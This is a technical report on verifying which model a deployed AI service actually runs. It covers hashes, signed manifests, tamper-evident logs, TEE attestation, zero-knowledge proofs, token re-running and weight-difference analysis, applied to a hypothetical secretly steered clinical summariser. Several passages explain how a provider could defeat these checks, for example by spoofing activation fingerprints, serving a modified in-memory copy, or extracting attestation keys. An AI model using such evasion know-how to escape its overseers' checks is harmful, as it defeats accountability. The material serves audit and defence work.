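Indiana's approach would suit AI best because it classifies files by what they can do. A steering vector that can shorten a clinical summary would count as critical even if the company described it as a setting or as data.

The Nevada draft would also delete the older text's useful requirement that each machine keep a record of at least its last ten software modifications, with the date, component and reason for each. That requirement was still rather weak. An AI company should keep every record, because otherwise someone could hide a modification by making ten trivial ones after it.

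### Hash validation of voting systems

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* explains that a laboratory testing voting systems for the commission compiles the vendor's source code itself and records the hash of each resulting file. This "trusted build" links the installed program to the source code that the laboratory examined. An AI laboratory that quantised the certified weights itself would establish a similar link.

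According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), the state obtains the trusted hashes from the Commission and sends them to county officials as encrypted files, with the passcode in a separate email. When new equipment arrives, officials must check every ballot-marking device, scanner and vote-counting computer. Before each election, they recheck ten devices of each type or 5% of that type, whichever is fewer. They then keep the test materials under seal for 22 months.

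The sampling rule exempts most devices from the second check. A county with 60 ballot-marking devices has to check only three of them. A random sample of three has a 5% chance of including a single altered device, and if six have been altered, about a 28% chance of including at least one. An auditor who sampled three of the summariser's 60 servers would face the same odds, but software can hash all 60 in parallel, so there is little reason to sample.

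If the hashes don't match, the Texas training slides tell officials to check that they used the right file and followed the right steps, then to contact the vendor or the state. A slot machine in Kansas is automatically taken out of service after a mismatch, but the Texas slides don't mention doing this. For a hospital product, the Kansas approach could interrupt a service that clinicians rely on, so the regulator should agree in advance what the hospital will use instead.

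Who runs the check matters as much as who holds the hash. Zero Day's *Voting’s Hash Problem* quotes an email from a state election office to ES&S, a voting-machine vendor. The office warned that if the technician who installed the software also validates it, the process "loses one of its major purposes", which is to keep the vendor honest. Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* adds that under the ES&S contract, the buyer would lose the warranty unless ES&S did the acceptance testing itself.

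Federal rules also say that officials should be able to verify the software without using any program installed on the voting system. Princeton CITP found that ES&S's hash-checker did not meet this requirement. An AI auditor who asked the summariser's server to report its own hash would make the same mistake.

### A manifest for a steered model

In August 2026, Camargo proposed a manifest with separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, retrieval, activation policy, logit policy and sampler. The table describes each entry, adds an entry for the serving code and shows which hashes would change if the company made only one of its two changes to the summariser.

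| Entry | What the company hashes | Steering vector only | Drug-name edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight matrix and adapter | Same | Changes |
| System prompt | Exact text | Same | Same |
| Retrieval | Document index and search settings, or "none" | Same | Same |
| Activation policy | Vector, layer, strength, token positions and trigger condition, or "none" | Changes | Same |
| Logit policy | Rules that adjust token scores, or "none" | Same | Same |
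| Sampler | Selection method and settings | Same | Same |
| Serving code | Exact version | Changes if the code that applies the vector is new | Same |

Camargo leaves the serving code out of the manifest but includes it, along with a time, in a separate formula for a signed statement about a running system. The serving code belongs in both, because different code could apply the same vector at a different layer or ignore the trigger condition.

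The company should hash the word "none" for an unused entry instead of leaving it blank, so that an auditor can tell whether the company declared that version 1.0 has no steering or failed to mention steering at all. The activation entry won't reveal every change that acts like steering, because a company can build some steering into the weights.

One signature should cover the whole manifest. If an approved vector and an approved edit had separate signatures, the company could combine them even if nobody had tested them together. A regulator that approved all eight configurations of the vector and the edit would hold eight signed manifests.

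Camargo suggests that the company could keep its policies private and publish only the hashes. Authorised auditors could still check whether anything had changed between evaluation and release. But a plain hash doesn't hide a setting that has few possible values. If the sampler entry contained only a temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, a competitor could hash all 21 possibilities and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and giving that number only to the auditor.

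Camargo's paper is conceptual and doesn't test the manifest on a real service. The hashes also don't show how large a change is. Raising the strength from 4 to 4.01 would produce a new activation hash, and so would installing an entirely different vector.

### Logs that reveal missing records

A manifest describes a model at one moment, so it would miss a vector that the company removed before an inspection. Camargo therefore also proposes a signed log of every policy change.

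The usual way to protect such a log is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also depends on the hash of the record before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Suppose record 1 installs the brevity vector at strength 2, record 2 raises the strength to 4, and record 3 adds the drug-name edit. If an engineer deletes record 2 or changes its 4 to a 3, the hash stored with record 3 no longer matches the records before it.

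An engineer who controls the whole log can still alter a record undetected by recalculating every later hash, or can delete just the newest records. The company can make such changes detectable by sending the regulator the latest hash every day. The regulator doesn't have to read the log, because any later rewriting would conflict with a hash it already holds.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested a hash-chained log in a simulated credit business. When a rule for screening applicants changed, a program proposed changes to the screening procedure. A gate tested each proposal against past cases and wrote a record before anything was deployed. All 540 logs, containing 43,814 records, passed verification. The simulation used fixed rules in place of language models and had no human approval step. The result shows that the logging code worked, but not that it would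 withstand a dishonest insider.

The log included rejected proposals, which would be valuable to an auditor. In the main version of the experiment, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals. One rejected proposal would have stopped the program from flagging people on official lists. It would have removed 287 false alarms but turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions into errors. Logging failed tests in the same way would make it harder for the summariser's maker to retest a vector until it passed and show the auditor only that result.

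A log can be intact and still record bad decisions. The 540 logs appear to come from six versions of the program, each run 90 times. In one version, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a much weaker check, and the program accepted 309 harmful changes. The logs from that version apparently verified as well as the others.

Akhtyamov also acknowledges that the log covers the operator's changes but not the model provider's. If the summariser's maker rented its language model from another company, that company could add a steering vector and the maker's log would still verify. Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version and sampling settings fixed, recording what outside tools return, and regularly running a set of test prompts. The prompts might expose the provider's vector, but only if they met its trigger condition.

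His own solution is to let the system change its instructions and tools but never its weights, because engineers can't break a weight update down into named changes. This objection is fair for ordinary fine-tuning but weaker for a rank-one edit, because a log can record the edit's two vectors, u and v, in full.

### Weight edits as repeatable recipes

BrainSurgery, the tool from Barmina and colleagues, could supply the missing description of a weight edit. Engineers usually edit weights with a custom Python script, in which the edit is mixed up with code for loading, checking and saving files. A BrainSurgery user instead writes a short plan in YAML, a plain-text format, that lists the input files, each operation in order and the output. For the drug-name edit, the plan could:

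- load the version 1.0 weights and the lists u and v;
- multiply u by vᵀ and add the result to the right matrix at layer 17;
- check that every other matrix still equals the original;
- save the new weights and list the differences from version 1.0.

An auditor with the same inputs could run the plan and compare the result with version 1.1. If the matrices matched exactly, the auditor would know that the declared edit accounted for the whole difference in the weights.

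Barmina and colleagues tested 13 cases with a separate checking program that they also wrote. All 679 output matrices and other blocks of numbers matched the expected result. The 664 that the plans should have left alone were unchanged byte for byte.

The plans may not be easier to review than ordinary code. In another test, AI coding agents reviewed edits, some of which contained a deliberate error. They rejected every faulty BrainSurgery plan, but their balanced accuracy, which also counts correct edits they rejected, was 94.2%, compared with 95.0% for Python. The plans that agents wrote were roughly half as long as their Python scripts, which might help human reviewers, but the researchers lacked the resources for a controlled study with people.

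The record should include the plan and the exact tool and version used. When BrainSurgery was used to reproduce edits from another program, MergeKit, 6 of 27 benchmark comparisons showed a statistically detectable difference. The company should also hash the finished files, because an interrupted save can leave an incomplete model on disk. BrainSurgery does not determine whether anyone authorised an edit, so the company has to link the plan to a change request and an approval. It also covers only weights, so the brevity vector would need its own record.

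### The Grok prompt change

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

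An engineer could install a steering vector without approval in much the same way. The approval step failed, but xAI evidently had some record of the change, because it gave an approximate time for it.

An automatic log would have recorded the new prompt, the time, the account that made the change and the lack of approval. If software had compared the live prompt's hash with the approved one every few minutes, it could have alerted staff soon after the change. Neither measure would have blocked the change, though, unless the deployment software refused to install unapproved prompts. The log would also have missed the change if the person had bypassed both logging and review. And if a manager had approved the same prompt, every record would have looked normal.

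Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read the instructions xAI says it uses. If someone had produced the same replies with a steering vector, the published prompt would not have changed.

### Matching files on a server that runs something else

Some voting machines display a hash that outsiders can check. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes how the machine signs its system hash, software version and the current time with a key held in a security chip, then shows the result as a QR code. The signature and time make it hard to pass off an old result, or one from another machine, as the machine's current one.

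A server is harder to check, because it can store one model and run another. The summariser's maker could keep the certified files on disk, where they would match the signed manifest, while the server answered requests from a modified copy in memory. A fresh random seed wouldn't expose the copy, because the server could use the certified files to calculate the right answer. The log would also be intact if nobody had recorded the modification.

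Hashes, manifests and logs can therefore identify what the company stored and declared, but not which weights and vector produced a particular summary. Establishing that requires evidence from the computation itself, such as remote attestation.

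## Proof of which computation ran

An auditor has three ways to tie an answer to the model that produced it. The hardware that runs the model can sign a statement of what it loaded, or the company can prove mathematically that an answer follows from weights it committed to earlier. The auditor can also re-run past requests on a reference model, a trusted copy of the certified version.

All three methods compare an answer with a declared configuration. If the regulator has approved version 1.1 of the summariser, the declaration must include the brevity vector, or answers from that version will fail the check.

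### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a computer whose contents even the operating system can't read or alter. When software loads into the region, the hardware hashes it. This hash is called the measurement, and the hardware signs it with a secret key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

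σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

where the nonce is a random number that the auditor chooses for each check. The auditor verifies the signature with the matching public key, then compares the measurement with the one recorded at certification. Like the seeds in Kansas's slot-machine checks, the nonce stops the company from reusing an old report.

A fresh report could still come from a different server than the one answering clinicians. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the protected code includes the key for its encrypted connection in the report. The hospital's software can then confirm that it is connected to the attested server.

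Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor is not enough. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU's memory and to data travelling between the two processors. It also signs its own evidence, which the auditor checks alongside the main report.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use this hardware to link each answer to a set of weights. KNOX is a prototype regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a regulator can monitor an AI system before release. For every answer it signs

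H(w, x, y) and the GPU's evidence

where w is the weights, x the input and y the output. A regulator that holds the hash of the certified weights can check whether the record names the same ones.

Getting a signature from the hardware takes about 3 to 5 milliseconds. KNOX therefore uses the hardware to certify a second key, which it generates inside the TEE, and signs individual records with that key in about 0.1 milliseconds. In tests with models of 8 to 14 billion weights, KNOX's checks and records together added less than 1% to the running time. This figure excludes the one-time hashing of the weights and the slowdown from the TEE itself, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The tests covered attacks on AI agents, such as malicious instructions hidden in the outputs of their tools, but did not cover a provider secretly steering its own model.

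### What the measurement has to cover

Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, KNOX's record would still be valid if the company secretly added the brevity vector to version 1.0. Whether an auditor could find the vector depends on how the software applies it:

- If the vector is part of the software that loads at launch, the measurement changes and the auditor sees a mismatch.
- If the server loads a plug-in after launch, the launch measurement stays the same.
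- If the approved server code already has a steering feature that reads its vector and strength from a settings file, neither the code nor the weights change.

KNOX itself has this kind of gap. Its hardware report covers the core of the operating system at launch, but doesn't directly cover the filters KNOX installs later to restrict each agent. Duddu and colleagues suggest recording the filters in a runtime measurement register, which software can add to but can't rewrite. A company could record its steering settings the same way. The serving code would hash the manifest's activation policy before applying it, and add the hash to the register.

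A weight edit could also escape notice, because KNOX hashes the weights once per run and code inside the TEE could add uvᵀ to a matrix in memory afterwards. The regulator therefore has to know what the serving code does. Xie and colleagues point out that attestation establishes which code is running but not that the code is benign. Someone has to read the published source and confirm that it produces the measured program.

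### Attesting models that the auditor can't see

When a company doesn't want to show an auditor its code or weights, the auditor usually gets the expected hash from the company and learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

Imamura proposes running the audit inside a TEE as well. The audit program is public, so anyone can compute its measurement. The program reads the private file, runs the tests, and has the hardware sign the file's hash, the test settings and the results. When a server later attests that it has loaded a file with the same hash, the auditor can link the test results to the running system without seeing the file.

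In one of Imamura's examples, an open-source server runs a language model from a file of weights. The auditor inspects the server's code and confirms its measurement, and the server adds the hash of the weights to its signed evidence. For the summariser, the test could be the comparison of allergies on 1,200 long notes. The hash would have to cover the vector and its settings, since the results depend on them.

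The certificate covers only the test that produced it. A developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates specify the test settings. A shared software library on the server can also change while the audited program stays the same. Such a library would be a convenient place to apply a vector, so it has to be measured separately.

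Imamura built a much smaller system than the language model example. It ran a security scanner on Python scripts inside Intel SGX, a type of TEE, and produced a valid signed report. This demonstrates the signing step but provides little evidence about the resources needed to audit a large model.

### Sampling layers on a device

Phones and other small devices often have too little protected memory for a language model. Arm's TrustZone, for instance, typically offers 10 to 32 megabytes. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model outside the protected memory and copies a few randomly chosen layers into it after every 100 tokens.

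The device's vendor first alters each layer slightly to embed a watermark, a secret pattern that appears in the layer's output on certain stored inputs. If a sampled layer doesn't reproduce its pattern, the device blocks the model. These checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for models with 4-bit weights and 8.3% for those with 8-bit weights. Running the entire model piece by piece inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) increased it by 473% and 626%, respectively.

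If someone alters t of a model's L layers and the device checks k layers in each of r rounds, the chance of missing them all is

[C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ʳ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model has 36 layers, an attacker alters four, and the device checks four at a time. The attacker escapes a single round 61% of the time, but ten rounds only 0.7% of the time. The summariser's drug-name edit alters just one layer. In a model of the same size, it would escape one round 89% of the time and ten rounds 31% of the time.

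Even these figures hold only if the edit disturbs the watermark. Fine-tuning four layers disturbed it in Zhang and colleagues' test, but ROME edits are designed to leave most inputs nearly unaffected, so the watermark might survive them. A steering vector would leave every layer's watermark intact. AttestLLM relies on software beneath the operating system to monitor the model's memory for run-time changes such as an added adapter.

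AttestLLM protects a device vendor from resellers who install other models. The vendor holds the watermark keys, so the system doesn't protect a regulator from a dishonest vendor.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge attestation reports. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail that extracts the key by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. KNOX's security claims exclude physical attacks.

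This is a serious weakness when the summariser's maker owns the servers, because the maker has physical access and a possible motive. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that run the audits. The machines that run the certified model need the same protection, which a large cloud provider with no stake in the result could supply.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its weights without revealing them and without special hardware. It first publishes a commitment, Com(W), which fixes the weights W but hides their values. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), the proof then establishes that there are weights W that match Com(W), and that the declared architecture A, run with those weights on the input x, gives the output y.

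The proof covers every step of the calculation, so an undeclared steering step breaks it. Suppose the declared step gives Wx = (3, 3). If the server adds a steering vector (0, 1) at strength 4, the next layer receives (3, 7), which doesn't satisfy the declared equation. The company could still prove what the unsteered model would have answered, but if the steering changed the answer, the proof wouldn't match the summary the clinician received.

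An undeclared weight edit fails because the edited weights no longer match the commitment. To use the brevity vector openly, the company would add the steering step to A, commit to the vector along with the weights, and have the regulator approve both.

Gong and colleagues note that such a proof does not show that the committed weights are the ones the certifier examined. The testing laboratory should therefore compute the commitment from the certified file. These proof systems generally use whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, so the laboratory should certify the converted model, as with quantisation.

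Generating a proof is slow compared with generating the answer. The table's figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, are from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), and the more recent times are from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

| Model size | Text length | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0.12 billion weights | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
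| GPT-2 Medium, 0.36 billion | 16 tokens | 222 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large, 0.77 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| 0.125 billion | 512 tokens | 16 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Four models of 1 to 2 billion | 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | One run of the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | Karvonen and colleagues |

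The rows don't show which system is fastest, because the tests used different hardware and measured different work. The GPT-2 tests used 32 processor threads. The zkLLMPoT figures come from a system for proving how a model was trained, and they count only the operations that system covers.

Proofs for longer notes would take more time. In zkLLMPoT's tests on the four models of 1 to 2 billion weights, a step called softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. Softmax is part of attention, which compares every token with every other, so its proving time grows with the square of the text's length. A note of 1,500 words has roughly 2,000 tokens, about four times as many as in these tests, so this step could take around 16 times as long.

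Karvonen and colleagues also quote an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. A transformer can process a finished text in one pass, so proving that pass should be far quicker, though probably still too slow to do for every summary. The company could instead save its inputs and outputs and produce proofs only for requests the auditor selects later.

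*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work in parallel. For small models, each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes.

### Checking a random path through the model

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) give up some certainty to cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The company commits to all the activations from one run. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input, through one activation in each layer, and recalculates each activation on the path from the committed values in the layer before it and the correct weights.

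Checking isolated activations is simpler, but the researchers found that two models often differed noticeably only in their late layers, so a random check in an early layer could pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. In their experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, checking a whole path caught every substitute model that behaved very differently.

Anchuri and colleagues claim only that their method detects models whose behaviour differs substantially from what was intended. The check might catch the brevity vector, because the vector shifts many activations at layer 12 and the path has to cross that layer. The drug-name edit would be harder to catch, since it has little effect on most inputs. The experiments included neither kind of intervention. The method also reveals the activations it checks, so a company that wants to keep its model secret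 would need extra protection.

### Re-running requests on a reference model

An auditor with a reference model can give it a logged request and compare its answer with the original, but the two may differ even if the company has changed nothing. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always took the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. The auditor first has to measure this numerical floor, which is how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same request.

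Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes the other source of variation, the random numbers in the sampler. For each possible token i, a common type of sampler calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

and picks the token with the highest z. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score, T is the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and gᵢ is random noise computed from a seed. If the company and the auditor use the same seed, they get the same noise, and only the models' scores can differ. The auditor runs the reference model once over the finished answer and calculates, for each token,

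δ = z(reference model's choice) − z(company's token)

Suppose the company's summary so far reads "The patient is stable". The reference model gives z = 7.2 for a comma, 7.1 for "and", and 3.2 for a full stop. If "and" comes next, δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If a full stop comes next, δ is 4.0, which is hard to explain without some change to the model or its settings.

The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on approved hardware. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the chance that an altered batch scores higher than an honest one.

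Smaller changes were harder to detect. Raising the temperature of one Qwen model from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from honest variation when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. Approving more types of hardware therefore makes it easier for a company to hide a small intervention.

Karvonen and colleagues tested reduced precision, wrong sampler settings and simulated bugs, but apparently not steering or targeted edits. The brevity vector affects the choice of many tokens, so it would probably raise the average δ. The drug-name edit might change only two tokens in a 300-token summary, while rounding differences alone could change up to about six, so the auditor would do better to look for a single large δ than to count mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues describe alternative scores that give such outliers more weight.

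### Activation fingerprints

The company can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer, but its fixed threshold failed to detect small changes such as reduced precision. LOGIC instead records the 20 highest token probabilities at selected points. Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection. It recognised 4-bit weights from only two tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999, and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

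But a dishonest company can defeat fingerprints by writing a summary with the steered model, running the unsteered model over the finished text, and sending the fingerprint from the second run. The reference model would produce the same activations, so the steered summary would pass. Fingerprints are therefore better at detecting accidental errors than deliberate steering. Comparing tokens with a shared seed is harder to evade, because the auditor checks whether the reference model would have chosen the same tokens.

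This works only if the company can't choose the seed after seeing the answer. For example, it could calculate the seed from a request number that the hospital assigns. The company also has to commit to its log before it learns which requests the auditor will re-run. The hospital's own copies of the summaries would show whether the company had altered or left out any entries.

### How many requests to re-run

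Suppose the company steers a share q of its requests, and re-running a steered request reveals the steering with probability d. If the auditor re-runs n requests chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

The table assumes that d is 90%, an illustrative figure.

| Share of requests steered | 50 re-runs | 500 re-runs | 3,330 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
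| 1% | 36% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 36% | 95% |

If 10% of the hospital's notes exceed 1,500 words, 50 re-runs would probably expose an undeclared brevity vector. If the company steered only the notes of one small ward, which make up 0.1% of the total, the auditor would need about 3,330 re-runs. An auditor who suspected the trigger could re-run requests from that ward alone, and two re-runs would then give a 99% chance of detection.

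The formula doesn't account for false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, 500 re-runs of an unmodified model will produce about five flags, with a 99% chance of at least one, so a single flag isn't proof of steering. Re-running the flagged request on each approved type of hardware would show whether ordinary rounding could explain the difference.

### Choosing a method

The best method for the summariser depends on what the company is willing to show and whom the regulator is willing to trust.

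| | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chip makers, the physical security of the servers and the measured code | The cryptography and the link between the commitment and the certified file | The reference model, the log and the choice of seeds |
| Cost | Under 1% for KNOX, plus up to about 7% for the TEE | Often minutes of computation per request | One run of the reference model per sampled request |
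| Secrecy | Weights can stay secret, but someone has to inspect the serving code | Weights stay secret; the architecture is public | The auditor needs the weights, or a protected copy, and the patients' notes |
| Steering | Covered if the measurements include the code and settings that apply it | Covered if it changes the answer | Covered if it changes the tokens by more than rounding does |
| Weight edits | Covered if the hash describes the weights in use | Covered, because the commitment no longer matches | Covered if the sample includes requests that the edit affects |

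Re-running requests is the easiest first check for a regulator that can obtain the weights. It needs no special hardware, and the company only has to keep the requests, answers and seeds. Attestation suits continuous monitoring better because it can cover every answer with little overhead. The auditor could also re-run the requests behind some attested answers, which might expose a vector that the measurements missed.

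No regulator appears to have used any of these methods to check a deployed language model. KNOX's designers had in mind the regulatory sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires, but the system is still a research prototype. Karvonen and colleagues used re-running in a small study of companies that serve an open Llama model, without needing the companies' help. The closest regulatory practice may be Kansas's seeded checks of slot machines, although those examine the stored software and not the computation behind each result.

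## Finding weight edits by comparing versions

An auditor who has the weight files of two versions can subtract one from the other. Comparing hashes shows that a matrix at layer 17 changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the summariser. Subtraction also shows how large the change is and often what kind of edit was made. It is harder to tell from the numbers how the change affects the summaries.

### Subtracting the weights

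In the steering example, the matrix W had the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and removing one direction from it gave W'. The difference, W' − W, has the rows (−2, −1) and (0, 0).

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the others. W has rank two because neither row is a multiple of the other. The difference has rank one and equals uvᵀ, with u = (1, 0) and v = (−2, −1).

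Rounding in a stored file disturbs exact ranks, so engineers look at singular values. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components, whose sizes are its singular values. W has singular values of about 3.26 and 1.84, while the difference has 2.24 and 0. For the summariser, the auditor would expect the difference at layer 17 to have one large singular value and thousands of tiny ones left by rounding, and the difference for every other matrix to be zero.

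The pattern of changes across the whole model suggests how the maker changed it. Besides ROME, the table includes MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to better preserve other knowledge. Both spread a change over several layers.

| Difference from the reference model | Likely change |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | None in the weights |
| One MLP matrix, with one large singular value | A ROME-type edit of one fact |
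| All matrices that write to the residual stream, with one large singular value each and the same u | Removal of one direction |
| Several neighbouring MLP matrices, with few large singular values | MEMIT or AlphaEdit |
| Selected matrices, with at most r large singular values each | A merged LoRA of rank r |
| Most matrices, with many singular values above zero | Ordinary fine-tuning |

These patterns are only clues. A rank-one LoRA that the maker merges into a single matrix looks just like a ROME edit.

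An edit that the company has declared is easier to confirm. The auditor subtracts the declared uvᵀ as well and checks that only rounding errors remain. The Frobenius norm of a rank-one matrix equals its only nonzero singular value, so the auditor can also see at once whether the edit stays within the specimen plan's 1% limit.

Subtracting one version from the other can sometimes reveal an edit even after quantisation, which changes the hash of every matrix. Suppose a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns picks up rounding errors whose combined size is 10% of the matrix's. If the errors behave like random noise, they spread over all 4,096 singular values, and the largest singular value is about 2/√4,096, or 3%, of their combined size. That is 0.3% of the size of the matrix, so a rank-one edit at the 1% limit would still stand out. Real rounding errors aren't perfectly random, so the auditor should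 quantise version 1.0 in the same way and measure the largest singular value that rounding alone produces.

### Working out which fact changed

An auditor can't tell from u and v alone that the edit concerns a drug, but can use the reference model to look for inputs that trigger the edit. For an input x, the edit adds u(vᵀx) to the matrix's output. The auditor runs the hospital's list of drug names through version 1.0, records the input to the matrix at each name, and ranks the names by the size of vᵀx. ROME keeps the change small for other subjects, so the renamed drug should rank near the top.

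Early research on detecting edits looked at how a model answers. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used four methods to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They trained a simple classifier to separate edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, the classifier received the last layer's activations just before the model answered and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities.

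Facts edited with ROME were easy to detect because the model's confidence in them was unusually high. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of edited facts that the classifier found with the share of flagged facts that had been edited. With only 126 training examples, F1 was 91–98% for ROME, 74–89% for MEMIT, and 54–81% for two methods that train a separate network to compute the edits.

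This classifier needs a list of facts to check, and the researchers assumed that its user knows which editing method to look for. An auditor can easily get a list of drug names, but has no such list when the suspected edit could be about anything.

### Reading and reversing edits without the original weights

A hospital that downloads an open model may have no trusted copy to compare it with. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that an edited matrix can reveal the new answer an edit introduced, without the original matrix.

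Their tracing method, EditScope, trains a model to output the new answer introduced by an edit to one of its weight matrices. The researchers made 600 edits with known new answers. They inserted each edited matrix into the model in turn, gave the model five meaningless tokens as input, and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model produced that edit's new answer. They then tested the model on matrices with edits that were not used in training.

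To reverse an edit, they computed the singular values of the edited matrix itself and removed the largest components, because they expected an edit strong enough to override a fact to be among them. The table gives the results for ROME edits. The last column shows each model's best result, measured by whether its next token again matched the original model's.

| Model | New answer identified | New answer identified, unfamiliar kinds of fact | Original answer restored |
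|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

EditScope identifies only the new answer. For the summariser, it might produce the new brand name without showing which drug the name now belongs to. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the kind of fact that was edited, such as a person's citizenship. With 30 kinds to choose from, it was right 27% of the time on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

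The auditor also has to know which matrix to read. In the two GPT models, editing a matrix made its rows point in much more similar directions, so it was easy to spot, but this didn't happen in Llama 3. EditScope was right less than 3% of the time on AlphaEdit's edits, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to AlphaEdit making the new answer less dominant.

Reversing an edit doesn't always restore the original answer. In one example, Llama 3 was edited to say that the singer Doug Paisley is a Belgian citizen. The original model had called him Canadian, but after the edit was reversed, the model called him American. An auditor who has version 1.0 should reload the archived matrix rather than reverse the edit.

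The same technique gives a rough test of whether anyone has edited a matrix. The researchers removed up to 15 components, one after another, and measured how often the model's continuation of a random Wikipedia passage changed. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The difference was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 with an edited matrix and 1.36 with an unedited one.

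Edits of different facts also seem to depend on many of the same weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a separate mask for each combination of three models and two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. A mask is a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero. For ROME, they trained on 3,000 edits and tested on 1,700 others about the same ten kinds of fact.

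The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the matrix. On edits not used to train the masks, the model went back to preferring the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. The rate was above 70% for four of the six combinations.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts but leave them in the weights. They argue that the edited matrix adds such a strong signal to the residual stream that attention in later layers concentrates on it. If this is right, version 1.1 of the summariser still contains the outdated brand name and might produce it when a note refers to the drug in an unusual way. The acceptance tests for the edit should include such notes.

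### Scanning for altered safety training

A regulator may worry less about single facts than about whether someone has weakened a model's refusal of harmful requests. Anyone can modify an open model and upload the result as a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights). One common modification, abliteration, uses the same projection that turned W into W' to remove the direction along which the model represents refusal.

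Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two measurements to detect this. One is the distance between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured along the refusal direction and divided by the same distance in a reference model. The result is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as the direction disappears. The other comes from the singular values σ of the weight difference:

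E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

E₁ equals 1 when a single component accounts for the whole difference, as it does for W' − W. Hurtado averages E₁ over matrices in the middle layers.

E₁ can catch the removal of several refusal directions, which the activation measurement may miss, but it also responds to harmless edits. Any rank-one edit scores 1 in the matrix it changes, so by this measure an edit that corrects a drug name looks the same as abliteration. In one of Hurtado's tests, an edit that restored a model's refusals also scored 1.

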